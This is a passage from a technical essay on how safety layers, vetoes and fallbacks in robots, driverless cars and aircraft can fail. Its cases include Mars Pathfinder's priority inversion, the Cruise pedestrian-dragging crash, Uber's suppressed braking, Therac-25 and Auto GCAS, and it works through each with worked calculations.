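| Option | Too close to a person by | Short of charge by | Late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver, then recharge | 0 | 3% | 0 |
| Recharge, then deliver | 0 | 0 | 40 minutes |
| Recharge by a short cut past a worker, then deliver | 0.1 m | 0 | 35 minutes |

The distance rule eliminates the shortcut, and the charge rule eliminates delivering first. So the robot recharges first and delivers late, no matter how many other minor goals an early delivery would have served.

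Censi and colleagues let a rulebook leave some pairs of rules unranked so that developers can settle their order later, and they let developers combine rules of equal rank using weights. They prove that adding a new rule at the bottom never reverses an existing preference, but adding one higher up can. Developers can also let the car learn lower-ranked details from data, such as how much room local drivers leave, while the safety rules above stay fixed.

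When a controller adds up violations of rules of the same rank, several small violations can outweigh a large one. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) prevents this by comparing the worst violation among the top-ranked broken rules instead of the sum. Chang and colleagues point to a similar choice in scoring a single rule about clearance. A car scored on its closest approach avoids any one very near pass, while a car scored on the total over the journey may accept one near pass to avoid many slightly close ones.

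Two incidents on public roads show why Chang and colleagues want the ranking written down. A Waymo car swerved out of its lane, nearly into oncoming traffic, to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it. A Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Chang and colleagues interpret the second case as putting passengers' comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. A deep puddle can also be dangerous, so the manoeuvre alone does not prove that the car ranked comfort higher, but an investigator could check the ranking in an explicit rulebook.

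### When an urgent alarm never clears

Strict ranking also has a weakness: a false urgent alarm that never clears blocks every goal below it. Engineers call it starvation when a goal waits forever because others always come first. Suppose the delivery robot's battery gauge sticks at 8 per cent. The robot docks at the charger and stays there indefinitely because the reading never rises. Under the voting scheme, the three minor goals would have outvoted the false alarm, and the robot would have kept working.

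The robot can test the alarm by checking whether its response is working. If the charger normally adds 1 per cent a minute, a battery that starts at 8 per cent should read 18 per cent after ten minutes. If the gauge still reads 8 per cent, the residual of 10 percentage points shows that something is wrong, but not that the battery is full, because the charger may be dead and the gauge correct. The robot should therefore call a technician and hand its deliveries to other robots, rather than cancel the alarm when time runs out.

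Brooks's robot had a physical version of this problem. When its sonar was wrong, it sometimes selected a destination on the far side of a wall. It then drove toward the wall and stopped where the attraction of the goal and the repulsion of the wall almost cancelled out. A module that monitored for idleness detected that the robot had not moved for a few seconds and started a search for a new route, without having to diagnose the cause. Simon described a similar safeguard. His reasons for ending work on a goal included "impatience", when time has run out, and "discouragement", when every known method has failed.

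Starvation can also occur with no fault at all. If express parcels arrive steadily and always come first, an ordinary parcel may never leave the warehouse. The usual remedy is ageing, which raises a goal's priority the longer it waits:

p = p₀ + a · w,

where p₀ is the starting priority, w is the waiting time and a sets how fast the priority rises. Suppose ordinary parcels start at 0.4, express parcels start at 0.6, and both gain 0.01 a minute. An express parcel can then overtake an ordinary one only if it arrives within 20 minutes of it. As long as the robots can keep up with the orders overall, every parcel eventually goes out.

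Ageing, which raises a goal's priority as it waits, must not lift a minor goal to the level of an urgent one. If recharging has a fixed priority of 1.0, an ordinary parcel that has waited for over an hour reaches 1.0 and overtakes it, even though the wait doesn't make the delivery any safer. The designer can cap the priority of deliveries at 0.9, or let ageing reorder goals only within the same rank.

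### When the choice changes too often

A controller can also fail by switching goals too readily. If the delivery robot goes to charge when its battery falls below 16 per cent and leaves once it rises above 16 per cent, it will soon have to return. Hysteresis prevents this by using different limits for starting and stopping. The robot might start charging at 16 per cent and stop at 80.

*Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) shows how much harm rapid switching can do. The experiment used small wheeled robots, one as a rescuer and the others as stand-ins for people. The stand-ins drove towards a virtual hole they could not detect. The rescuer could save a stand-in by driving into its path, because the stand-in would turn away to avoid a collision. Every half second, the rescuer simulated about 30 possible actions, looked ten seconds ahead and scored the danger to each robot.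 It followed a strict ranking: if its choice affected a stand-in's safety, it chose the action safest for the stand-in, even at some risk to itself.

With one stand-in, the rescuer succeeded every time. In 33 runs with two approaching the hole together, it saved both 3 times, one 16 times and neither 14 times. In a blog post with the same title, Winfield (2014) reports that there was clearly time to save one. Videos showed the rescuer starting towards one robot, turning towards the other and reaching neither in time. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) attributes the "dithering" to the robot's ability to change its decision every half second.

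The ranking did not help because both stand-ins had the same rank. In many of the successful runs, the robot detected one stand-in's danger first because of small differences in starting position or timing. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule because they thought ethicists should decide whom a robot saves. That is reasonable when the two people differ in some relevant way, but when they don't, even choosing one at random and sticking to that choice would probably have saved more of them.

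A controller with hysteresis switches goals only if the new goal's score beats the current one's by a margin. If noise can shift each score by up to 0.05, the difference between them can change by up to 0.1, so a margin slightly above 0.1 prevents noise alone from causing a switch between goals whose true scores are equal. In Maes's network, the parameter for this controls how much earlier activation carries over, and she recommends carrying over more for robots with unreliable sensors.

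Starting afresh every half second also helped the rescuer. Each simulation began from the robots' actual positions, so prediction errors shrank as the rescuer got closer. A better design would keep updating the predictions but store the previous choice. The margin should apply only between goals of the same rank, or it could delay the response to a person who steps into the aisle.

### Mars Pathfinder: a correct ranking that did not hold

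Even with the right ranking and no false alarm, a minor task can delay an urgent one if it holds something the urgent one needs. This happened on Mars Pathfinder, a NASA lander whose computer repeatedly reset itself after it reached Mars in 1997. Reeves (1997), who led the flight software team, describes the fault in *What really happened on Mars*.

One processor ran all the lander's tasks, and more important tasks could interrupt less important ones. Eight times a second, a scheduling task with the highest priority in the flight software set up the next data exchange with the instruments. A distribution task, which ranked third, passed on the data from the last exchange and had to finish before the scheduling task ran again. A task that handled weather data ranked far lower.

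The weather task and the distribution task shared a list, and a lock let only one task change it at a time. Sometimes several medium-priority tasks interrupted the weather task while it held the lock. The distribution task then had to wait for the weather task, which could not run until the medium-priority tasks had finished. When the scheduling task next started, it detected that the distribution task had missed its deadline and reset the computer, as its designers intended. The lander kept the data it had collected, but the rest of the day's work had to wait until the next day.

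Engineers call this priority inversion, because medium-priority tasks in effect overtake a high-priority one. Suppose the weather task needs 2 more milliseconds to release the lock, and the medium-priority tasks have 120 milliseconds of work. The distribution task then waits 122 milliseconds, nearly the whole 125-millisecond cycle.

The repair was priority inheritance. While a task holds a lock, its priority becomes

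the higher of its own priority and that of any task waiting for the lock.

The weather task then gets the same priority as the distribution task. The medium-priority tasks cannot interrupt it, so it releases the lock after 2 milliseconds and returns to its normal priority.

The operating system already offered this option, and the team had used similar protection elsewhere, but Reeves says they "just missed it" for this lock. The supplier had left the option off by default to make the software faster. The team reproduced the fault on Earth in less than 18 hours by running the same activities repeatedly. Turning on inheritance affected every lock of the same kind, so they tested the change extensively before sending it to Mars.

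The fault had also appeared before the landing, but the team could not reproduce it and gave priority to the landing software. Reeves defends that decision because the team had designed the lander to recover from resets, even several during its descent. Their tests had assumed the best data rates they thought they could hope for, but the rates on Mars were higher.

One critic of priority inheritance called it incompatible with reliable real-time design. LinuxDevices' *Priority Inheritance* defends it as a useful tool that can be dangerous if engineers misuse it. Priority inheritance does not help, for example, if the task holding the lock has crashed or if two tasks each hold a lock that the other needs. The article agrees with the critic that engineers should analyse the timing in advance when deadlines are very strict.

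The same problem can happen with physical resources. Suppose a stocktaking robot is in the only aisle that leads to the charger, and the delivery robot is waiting behind it with a low battery. If the stocktaking robot keeps giving way to ordinary deliveries at each crossing, the delivery robot has to wait too. With priority inheritance, the stocktaking robot would take on the delivery robot's urgent priority until it cleared the aisle.

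### Fixed ranks or trade-offs?

The best argument for fixed ranking is that it protects urgent goals no matter how many minor goals there are. An inspector can read the order and check that recharging comes before deliveries, whereas with a table of weights the result changes with each combination of active goals. Some experimental results also support ranking. *ScenicRules* reports that its rulebooks agree well with people's judgments of driving, and *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection* reports that a hierarchical controller did better than a fully parallel one in a simulation with many competing goals. Neither result shows that ranking prevents accidents in actual use.

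The case for trade-offs is that strict ranking gives lower goals no weight whenever a higher one is at stake. If "stay as far from people as possible" ranks first, the robot should never enter an aisle with a person in it, because even one extra centimetre of distance matters more than a whole day's deliveries. People don't normally behave like this, and a warehouse would soon stop using such a robot. Small errors in measuring the top goal can also determine which action the robot takes, whatever the lower goals favour.

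Most of this objection disappears if the top rules have limits. The rule "Stay at least 0.2 metres outside the stopping distance" is fully satisfied in most situations, which leaves the robot free to compare its options on charge and lateness. Simon's thresholds do the same for needs that build up gradually. At 60 per cent charge, the robot can weigh a visit to the charger against its queue of parcels, but at 16 per cent the visit becomes urgent and outranks all its other errands.

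For the delivery robot, a few fixed ranks, with weights and ageing inside the lower ones, therefore seem better than either method alone. People would come first, then enough charge to reach the charger, then deliveries and other errands. The engineer would still have to make trade-offs when choosing the limits, before the robot starts work. For example, with a low-battery alarm at 25 per cent instead of 16, fewer robots would run out of charge in the aisles, but they would go to the charger more often.

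## When does a veto or fallback itself cause harm?

Braking, pulling over and cutting the power are physical actions, so a fallback can injure people just as an ordinary command can. On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet during a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk.

### Cruise: pulling over with a person under the car

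A human-driven car hit the woman first and threw her into the robotaxi's path. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs what followed from an investigation that Cruise commissioned:

| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software records a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
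| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the car's motion |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | The software responds to the wheel slip and begins a gradual stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable, stopped condition, and the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense.

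Cruise's software chose between pulling over and staying put according to the type of collision. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), a filing with the US road safety regulator, Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and therefore chose to pull over. Pulling over had little benefit. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car was already in the lane next to the curb and, in a second error, did not recognise this.

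The investigators found no hardware or software failure. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them as a person. Wheel slip was the only feedback that stopped the car, which might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The car did not come to its final stop until five seconds after the first wheelspin.

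Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said that its update would have kept the car stationary. Koopman goes further, arguing that after a collision the car should wait for remote assistance and not move until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it. Remote staff connected within five seconds, so the wait could have been short. After hitting something it cannot identify, a car should clearly wait even if it blocks traffic, because a short delay is much less harmful than driving over somebody. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged the original design.

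### Wuhan and San Francisco: stopping in traffic

Staying put can also be dangerous. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on main roads across Wuhan, China. According to 凤凰网's news report *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), 80 to 100 cars stopped, several drivers ran into the back of them, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. The report says the cars had lost contact with the company's cloud computers, which triggered a fallback that stopped them where they were.

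Police reported no injuries and gave a system fault as the preliminary cause. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that by early September the company had restarted the service in some outlying districts but still had not disclosed the cause. A lost connection is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed cause.

If that explanation is correct, a single fault triggered the same fallback in a large part of the fleet. Other drivers can usually avoid one stopped car, but a hundred can block a city's main roads and delay the staff who come to move them. Designers therefore have to assess a fallback for the whole fleet as well as for one machine. A draft Chinese national standard completed in June 2026 would require driverless cars to use their onboard systems to handle an unstable connection or the loss of remote assistance.

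The right fallback depends on what has failed. A car that has lost its data link but still has working cameras and brakes can drive slowly to the side of the road. The Cruise car's data link worked, but its picture of its surroundings was wrong, so it should not have moved.

Asking a person for help can also cause delays when many robots ask at once. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis treated dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but requests piled up and the delays added to congestion. Suppose ten staff can each answer two requests a minute, and 25 requests arrive every minute. The backlog grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the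 last will wait 15 minutes for an answer. A fallback that relies on remote staff needs enough of them to handle a surge in requests, or a safe default for when nobody answers.

Blocked roads can also delay help for people who have nothing to do with the robotaxis. In July 2026, the US regulator pressed developers to stop their cars from impeding emergency services (Leong, 2026, *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*).

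### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Cutting the power makes most factory machines safer, but a robot that balances on two legs may fall over. Suppose a humanoid 1.7 metres tall loses power while leaning 2 degrees. If it falls like a stiff, uniform rod, its lean θ at first grows approximately as

θ = 2° · cosh(t/T), where T = √(2L/3g).

L is the robot's height, 1.7 metres, and g is 9.8 m/s², so T is 0.34 seconds. The lean reaches 30 degrees after about 1.2 seconds, and the head hits the floor at √(3gL), or about 7 m/s. A real robot's knees would probably buckle and slow the fall, but anyone within 1.7 metres could still be hurt.

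One solution is to lower the robot before the power goes off, so that it has a much shorter distance to fall. In September 2026, Agility Robotics introduced Digit 5, a humanoid that monitors its surroundings for people. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how the robot moves out of the way, stands still or kneels into a seated position, depending on what it detects.

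However, sitting down takes time. If it takes two seconds and a worker approaches at 1.5 m/s, the worker covers 3 metres before the robot is seated. The robot must therefore start when the worker is at least 3 + 1.7 = 4.7 metres away to finish before the worker comes within the falling distance of 1.7 metres. At a blind corner, the robot may not detect anyone that early, and standing still under power may then be safer than starting to sit.

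The robot also needs power and working balance software until it has finished kneeling. An emergency-stop button that cuts the power at once would cause the fall that kneeling is meant to prevent. The button could instead start the kneeling movement and cut the power a few seconds later, but this does not help if the balance software has failed. In that case, the only protection may be to keep people far enough away that the robot cannot fall on them.

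### Which exit state when permission ends?

A robot may also have to stop because it has lost permission to act, for example when a supervisor cancels a job. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, distinguishes this from a fault or a hazard, since an action can be safe but no longer authorised. Stopping halfway through an action can also create a new risk, so somebody has to approve an exit state for each stage of the job in advance. For the delivery robot, these might be:

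| When permission ends, the robot is | Effect of stopping dead | Better exit |
|---|---|---|
| Driving down an empty aisle | Little risk | Brake |
| Crossing in front of a fire exit | It blocks the exit | Drive slowly to the next marked bay |
| Holding a parcel above a worker | The parcel stays overhead | Move the arm clear, then lower it |
| Pouring from a bottle | The liquid keeps running | Turn the bottle upright, then stop |

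Each of these exits except braking requires the robot to move after its permission has ended. The approval should therefore state exactly which movements the robot may still make. Otherwise, completing the task could be treated as "finishing safely".

Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing a robot by withdrawing permission at random points and comparing its behaviour with the approved plan. Random tests can easily miss short stages. If pouring takes 2 per cent of a job, the probability that 100 random withdrawals all miss it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Testers should also withdraw permission deliberately during each short or dangerous stage.

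### Deadlock: safe but stuck

A safety filter can also keep a robot from harm and leave it unable to do anything else. Suppose a pallet two metres wide stands across the delivery robot's path, and the shelf is directly behind the middle of the pallet. The task controller always commands the robot to drive straight towards the shelf. In a simple barrier-function filter for a robot that can move in any direction, the speed towards the pallet must satisfy

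speed ≤ γh,

where h is the distance left outside the safety margin. With γ = 1 per second, the robot may approach at 0.5 m/s when h is 0.5 metres, but at only 0.1 m/s when h is 0.1 metres. It creeps forward and never gets past.

Once the robot reaches the margin, the permitted command closest to "straight ahead" is to stop. Starting slightly to one side doesn't help. If the robot is 30 centimetres left of the centre line, the task controller's command points slightly right, towards the shelf. The filter allows this sideways motion, and the robot slides back to the middle of the pallet. With a round pillar, a small offset usually sends the robot around it.

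A planner can fix this by choosing a route around the pallet. The safety layer can report when it has cancelled most of the task controller's command for several seconds and the robot has made no progress. The planner can then set a temporary goal beyond one corner of the pallet. The filter correctly stopped the robot from driving into the pallet, so weakening it would be the wrong response.

Two robots can also block each other. If they meet head-on in a narrow aisle, both filters command a stop, and each robot waits for the other to move. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis blocked others during the San Francisco blackout and that operators might have to free particular cars first. This may be difficult with a system that treats every car as independent. In a warehouse, a rule that the lower-numbered robot reverses would end the deadlock.

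### The freezing robot

A robot in a crowd may stop because it classifies every path as unsafe. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the "freezing robot problem" in 2010. Suppose the delivery robot assumes that a worker may walk in any direction at 1.5 m/s. After one second, the worker could be anywhere in a circle 3 metres across, wide enough to block a 3-metre aisle. The robot finds no free path for the next second, even though the worker would probably have stepped aside.

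A robot that stops or swerves unexpectedly can itself get in people's way. Predicting each person's path more accurately is not enough to prevent this, because the paths depend on one another. People in a crowd make room for each other, and often for a robot too. Trautman and Krause therefore proposed predicting the movements of the robot and the people jointly. Trautman and colleagues later tested this in a university cafeteria over nearly 500 runs. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative planner.

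This remedy makes the robot rely on people to avoid it, but a worker carrying a large box may not see it. It seems best to assume cooperation when planning a route, but not when calculating the stopping distance. The robot can then slowly enter a moving crowd before a gap opens, and still stop if none does.

### Chattering between controllers

Near the edge of the safe set, small changes in the readings can switch a safety constraint on and off repeatedly. Jäger and colleagues warn that this chattering produces jerky control and wears out actuators. If the delivery robot's decision module runs ten times a second and alternates between driving and braking, it applies the brake five times a second, or 18,000 times an hour.

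One remedy is hysteresis, as with the battery limits for charging. The backup could take over when h falls to zero and return control only after h has stayed above 0.2 metres for one second. The delay must apply only to the return to normal control, so that the backup can still take over immediately.

A minimum time between switches also helps when there are several backup controllers, because switching rapidly between them can make the robot unstable even if each one steadies it on its own. Jäger and colleagues describe two ways to rule this out. The designer can prove that an energy-like measure of the robot's deviation falls at every switch, or require each controller to run long enough for that measure to decay.

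Blending the two controllers' commands avoids abrupt switches but can create a worse problem. The combined command is

u = (1 − σ) · u_task + σ · u_backup,

where σ rises from 0 to 1 as danger increases. Suppose a pillar is straight ahead. The task controller turns left at 0.4 radians per second, while the backup turns right at the same rate. At σ = 0.5 the two commands cancel, and the robot drives into the pillar, although either command alone would have avoided it.

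### When no command satisfies every constraint

Constraints that are reasonable individually can conflict. Suppose a worker ahead of the delivery robot requires it to brake at 1.2 m/s² or harder, but a forklift close behind requires it to brake at no more than 0.8 m/s². The motors and brakes could meet either requirement, but no single command can meet both. Engineers call such a problem infeasible.

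A program that searches for a permitted command will then find none. If the robot keeps carrying out its last command, it may continue to accelerate.

Relaxing a constraint means letting the program break it at a price. If b is the braking rate, the filter can choose the b that minimises

p_w · (1.2 − b)² + p_f · (b − 0.8)²,

where p_w and p_f are the penalties for falling short on the worker's constraint and the forklift's. This leaves out the smaller term that keeps the command close to the task controller's. The results are as follows:

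| Penalties, worker : forklift | Braking chosen | Shortfall for the worker | Excess for the forklift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 1.00 m/s² | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 9 : 1 | 1.16 m/s² | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Worker ranked strictly first | 1.20 m/s² | 0 | 0.40 |

The program now always returns an answer, but the answer no longer carries the original guarantee. If the designer can limit the relaxation to a constant ε, the barrier condition becomes

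dh/dt + γh ≥ −ε.

h cannot fall below −ε/γ. For the delivery robot at 1.2 m/s, braking 0.20 m/s² too gently corresponds to an ε of 0.15 m/s. With γ = 4 per second, h can fall to −0.15/4, or about −0.04 metres, so the robot may stop 4 centimetres inside its 20-centimetre margin. This is acceptable if the margin includes a reserve for such cases. If the margin covers only sensor errors, the relaxation uses up protection the robot may need.

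This calculation applies only while the relaxation stays below ε. If the robot needs to brake at 1.2 m/s² but a wet floor limits it to 0.8, the actuators determine how badly it breaks the constraint, whatever the penalty. The filter should then brake as hard as it can, sound a warning, and record the event as a loss of protection.

Designers should decide in advance which constraints to give up first. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between strict and soft constraints for a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft in formation with another. The safety layer must always keep the aircraft a minimum distance apart, but staying out of the lead aircraft's jet wash, the turbulent air behind its engines, is a "soft" constraint, because a quick pass may be harmless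 while lingering there can cause a loss of control. The warehouse equivalent might be to let the delivery robot block a fire exit for a few seconds while it avoids a worker.

### Uber: braking held back to avoid false alarms

Developers sometimes weaken a safety layer because it intervenes too often. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her, for example from a vehicle to a bicycle, and each change erased the record of how she had been moving, so the software failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

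The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact but then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake hard. The delay was supposed to give the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the operator had been looking at a phone.

At about 43 mph, or 19.2 m/s, the car would cover 23 metres in 1.2 seconds. If it had braked at 7 m/s² immediately, its speed on reaching her would have been

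√(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 23) = 6.8 m/s,

or about 15 mph. The actual speed was 39 mph. Real brakes take a moment to respond, so this is the best case, but it shows how much protection the delay removed.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's computer was driving. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of operators. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's system on.

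False alarms were a problem, because hard braking can cause a collision from behind. But the car could have begun to brake moderately while it checked the hazard. At 3 m/s², a one-second false alarm would have slowed the car by about 7 mph. If the hazard was real, the car would have started slowing sooner.

### Therac-25: interlocks replaced by software

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the accidents in a 1993 study. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented the beam from operating in a dangerous configuration. The manufacturer left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. The Therac-20's software had one of the same faults, but its hardware interlocks had kept that fault from injuring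 patients.

A second fault could make a software veto lapse for a moment. During setup, the program used a variable to record whether it still had to check the position of the machine's parts. Zero meant no check was needed. The program added one to the variable on every pass instead of setting it to a fixed number. The variable could hold only 256 values, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator who pressed the "set" button at that moment could start treatment with the parts in the wrong position.

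Operators had also learned to dismiss the Therac-25's warnings. The machine often stopped with unexplained error codes, and operators could continue by pressing a single key. In one accident in Texas, the screen showed "Malfunction 54" and indicated an underdose. The operator pressed the key, and the patient received a second overdose. The eventual modifications included a hardware circuit that could shut off the beam, restoring protection that was independent of the main software.

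### Why people bypass guards

Workers often bypass safeguards on ordinary machines. In 2006 the federation of German accident insurers, then called HVBG, published a survey of safety specialists in metalworking, who estimated that workers had bypassed about 37 per cent of protective devices at least some of the time, and that this contributed to about a quarter of machine accidents. These estimates come from one industry, and people who bypass guards have reasons to hide it, so the true figures could easily be different.

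False alarms help explain why workers bypass safety devices. Suppose a light beam protects the station where workers load the delivery robots, and dust triggers it 20 times a shift. If each restart takes three minutes, the workers lose an hour per shift. Over two years of 230 shifts each, they see 9,200 false alarms. If the beam prevents one injury in that time, nearly all of the workers will have known it only as a nuisance. Taping over the sensor saves them an hour every shift, at the risk of a rare accident that may happen to somebody else.

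Telling workers to follow the rules doesn't remove this incentive, so the employer should first deal with the dust. Some jobs, such as clearing a jam, may also require the machine to move with the guard open. For these, designers can provide a mode in which the machine moves very slowly and only while the worker holds down a switch. If somebody still has to override a safeguard, the override should expire automatically and be logged, so that engineers can see which safeguards are overridden often and need a better design.

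### When a learning controller relies on the filter

A controller that learns by trial and error can come to depend on the filter that corrects it. Suppose the delivery robot's controller earns points for fast deliveries and trains with a barrier-function filter in place. At 1.2 m/s with 0.10 metres to spare, the filter with γ = 4 requires braking of at least 1.07 m/s². Whether the controller proposes to accelerate at 0.5 m/s² or brake at 1.0 m/s², the robot brakes equally hard and the controller earns the same points. Because the points don't reflect how much worse the first proposal was, the controller may learn to drive at people and rely on the filter to brake.

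This matters because no filter is perfect. The accident rate is roughly

demands on the filter per hour × probability that it fails on a demand.

If the filter fails once in 10,000 demands and the controller needs it once in 100 hours, the robot has an accident about once in a million hours. If the controller needs the filter ten times an hour, the same failure rate per demand causes an accident about once in 1,000 hours.

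In a 2022 study, Nathaniel Hamilton, Kyle Dunlap and colleagues compared simulated controllers trained with and without safety filters, and found that training with a filter could make a controller dependent on it. However, Federico Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) that a controller may work against a filter added only after training, causing chattering and lower performance. In simulation and on a small drone, they found that including the filter in training could improve performance.

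The two results are compatible, since a controller can learn to work smoothly with a filter and still be dangerous without it. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the points r for every correction:

r_new = r − λ · ‖u_des − u_act‖².

With λ = 1, the penalty for proposing to accelerate at 0.5 m/s² is (0.5 + 1.07)², or about 2.5 points, while the penalty for proposing to brake at 1.0 m/s² is only 0.005. If λ is too large, the controller may learn to stay so far from people that it delivers very little.

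Developers can measure how much a controller depends on its safety filter by switching the filter off in simulation and counting collisions. The flight test that Hobbs and Heiner's team analysed would make a related comparison between one neural network trained with the safety layer and one trained without it. In service, a rise in corrections per hour could be an early warning that a retrained controller has started to rely on the filter.

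### Applying hazard analysis to the safety layer

Safety engineers can analyse the safety layer in the same way as any other controller. In their study of the planned flight test, Hobbs and colleagues applied STPA, the method that asks how each command could be unsafe, to a layer that prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside its permitted airspace. The layer's output goes to a selector that passes on either the computer's commands or those of a human safety pilot. The table gives some of the failures they identified:

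| What the layer does | Possible causes | Proposed requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Sends an unsafe command | The aircraft is outside the conditions the layer was designed for; a position report is wrong; the layer and the selector use different units | Cover every condition in which the layer may be active; check inputs against recent history and physical limits; agree on units |
| Sends a command too late | The clocks disagree; the calculation overruns its time slot | Use one clock; finish within part of the slot |
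| Sends no command | The data link fails; no safe command exists; the crew switch the layer off and on again when the aircraft is already too close | Alert the pilot; check the situation before the crew can switch the layer back on |

Confusing units can cause a large error. If the layer sends a speed of 300 feet per second and the selector reads it as 300 knots, the aircraft's target speed will be 69 per cent too high. Wrong position reports are dangerous for the same reason as the wrong angle readings on the 737 MAX.

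Safety layers can also interfere with one another. The aircraft has a monitor that hands control to the pilot if it exceeds certain limits on speed, angle or acceleration. If avoiding a collision requires a turn beyond those limits, the monitor could take control from the collision-avoidance layer mid-turn. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the layer to work within the monitor's limits, but leave open how large the buffer should be. A wrong status display could be just as serious, because if the monitor has handed over control and the pilot's display doesn't show it, nobody may be flying the aircraft.

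The study analyzes a test that had not yet taken place, so it identifies possible failures without estimating how often they occur. It also relies heavily on the safety pilot, who watches for jet wash, compares the instruments with the view outside and takes over when the layer fails. The aircraft is required to alert this pilot. A delivery robot has no such person on board, so it needs an automatic response instead, such as a watchdog timer that applies the brake if the safety layer sends no valid command for a tenth of a second.

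## How well do safety layers work in service, and how are they approved?

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has an unusually well-documented record for a safety layer that takes control from a person. It stops pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 26 per cent of the US Air Force's aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force developed the system over nearly three decades, and it entered service on Air Force F-16 fighters in 2014.

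### How Auto GCAS decides when to pull up

Thuloweit explains in *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the system continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain profile drawn from stored elevation data. When the path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear. The predicted path is the one the aircraft would follow during this recovery, so the system is an online backup check with a single fixed manoeuvre.

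A rough calculation shows how much height the manoeuvre needs. If the aircraft flies at speed v in a dive of angle θ and takes a time t to roll upright, it loses about

v · t · sin θ + v² · (1 − cos θ) / 4g.

A 5 g pull leaves about 4 g to curve the aircraft's path upward, because roughly 1 g goes to holding the aircraft up. An aircraft diving at 250 m/s and 45 degrees loses 177 metres of altitude during a one-second roll and another 467 metres during the pull, so the system must act at least 644 metres above the terrain.

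The student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in May 2016 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that he did not hear the cockpit voice warnings, "altitude" just above 11,000 feet and "pull up" at around 8,000, and that his instructor radioed three times. The student told Thuloweit's interviewers that he woke to the word "recover", was confused for a second and then pulled. Auto GCAS had already begun to roll the aircraft upright by then.

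A warning system alone would probably not have worked here. Pilots who lose consciousness this way are out for 12 seconds on average and need another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). An aircraft descending at roughly 900 feet a second loses nearly 11,000 feet in 12 seconds.

### Why preventing collisions ranks last

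The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements, with doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order proved critical to pilots' acceptance of the system, though they acknowledge that it seems counterintuitive for collision avoidance.

"Do no harm" means, among other things, that the recovery must leave the aircraft controllable and that the pilot can interrupt it. The recovery must not start during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, the system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. "Do not interfere" means that the system stays inactive during landings, and that the pilot can switch it off or choose a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying.

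The second requirement pushes the intervention to the last moment. The developers define the time available as the time left before a recovery would only just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. The developers used the pilots' choices to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system acts with less than 1.5 seconds available, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the intervention does not count as a nuisance. In the 45-degree dive above, the aircraft loses 265 metres of height in 1.5 seconds, so the system can act anywhere between 909 and 644 metres without being a nuisance.

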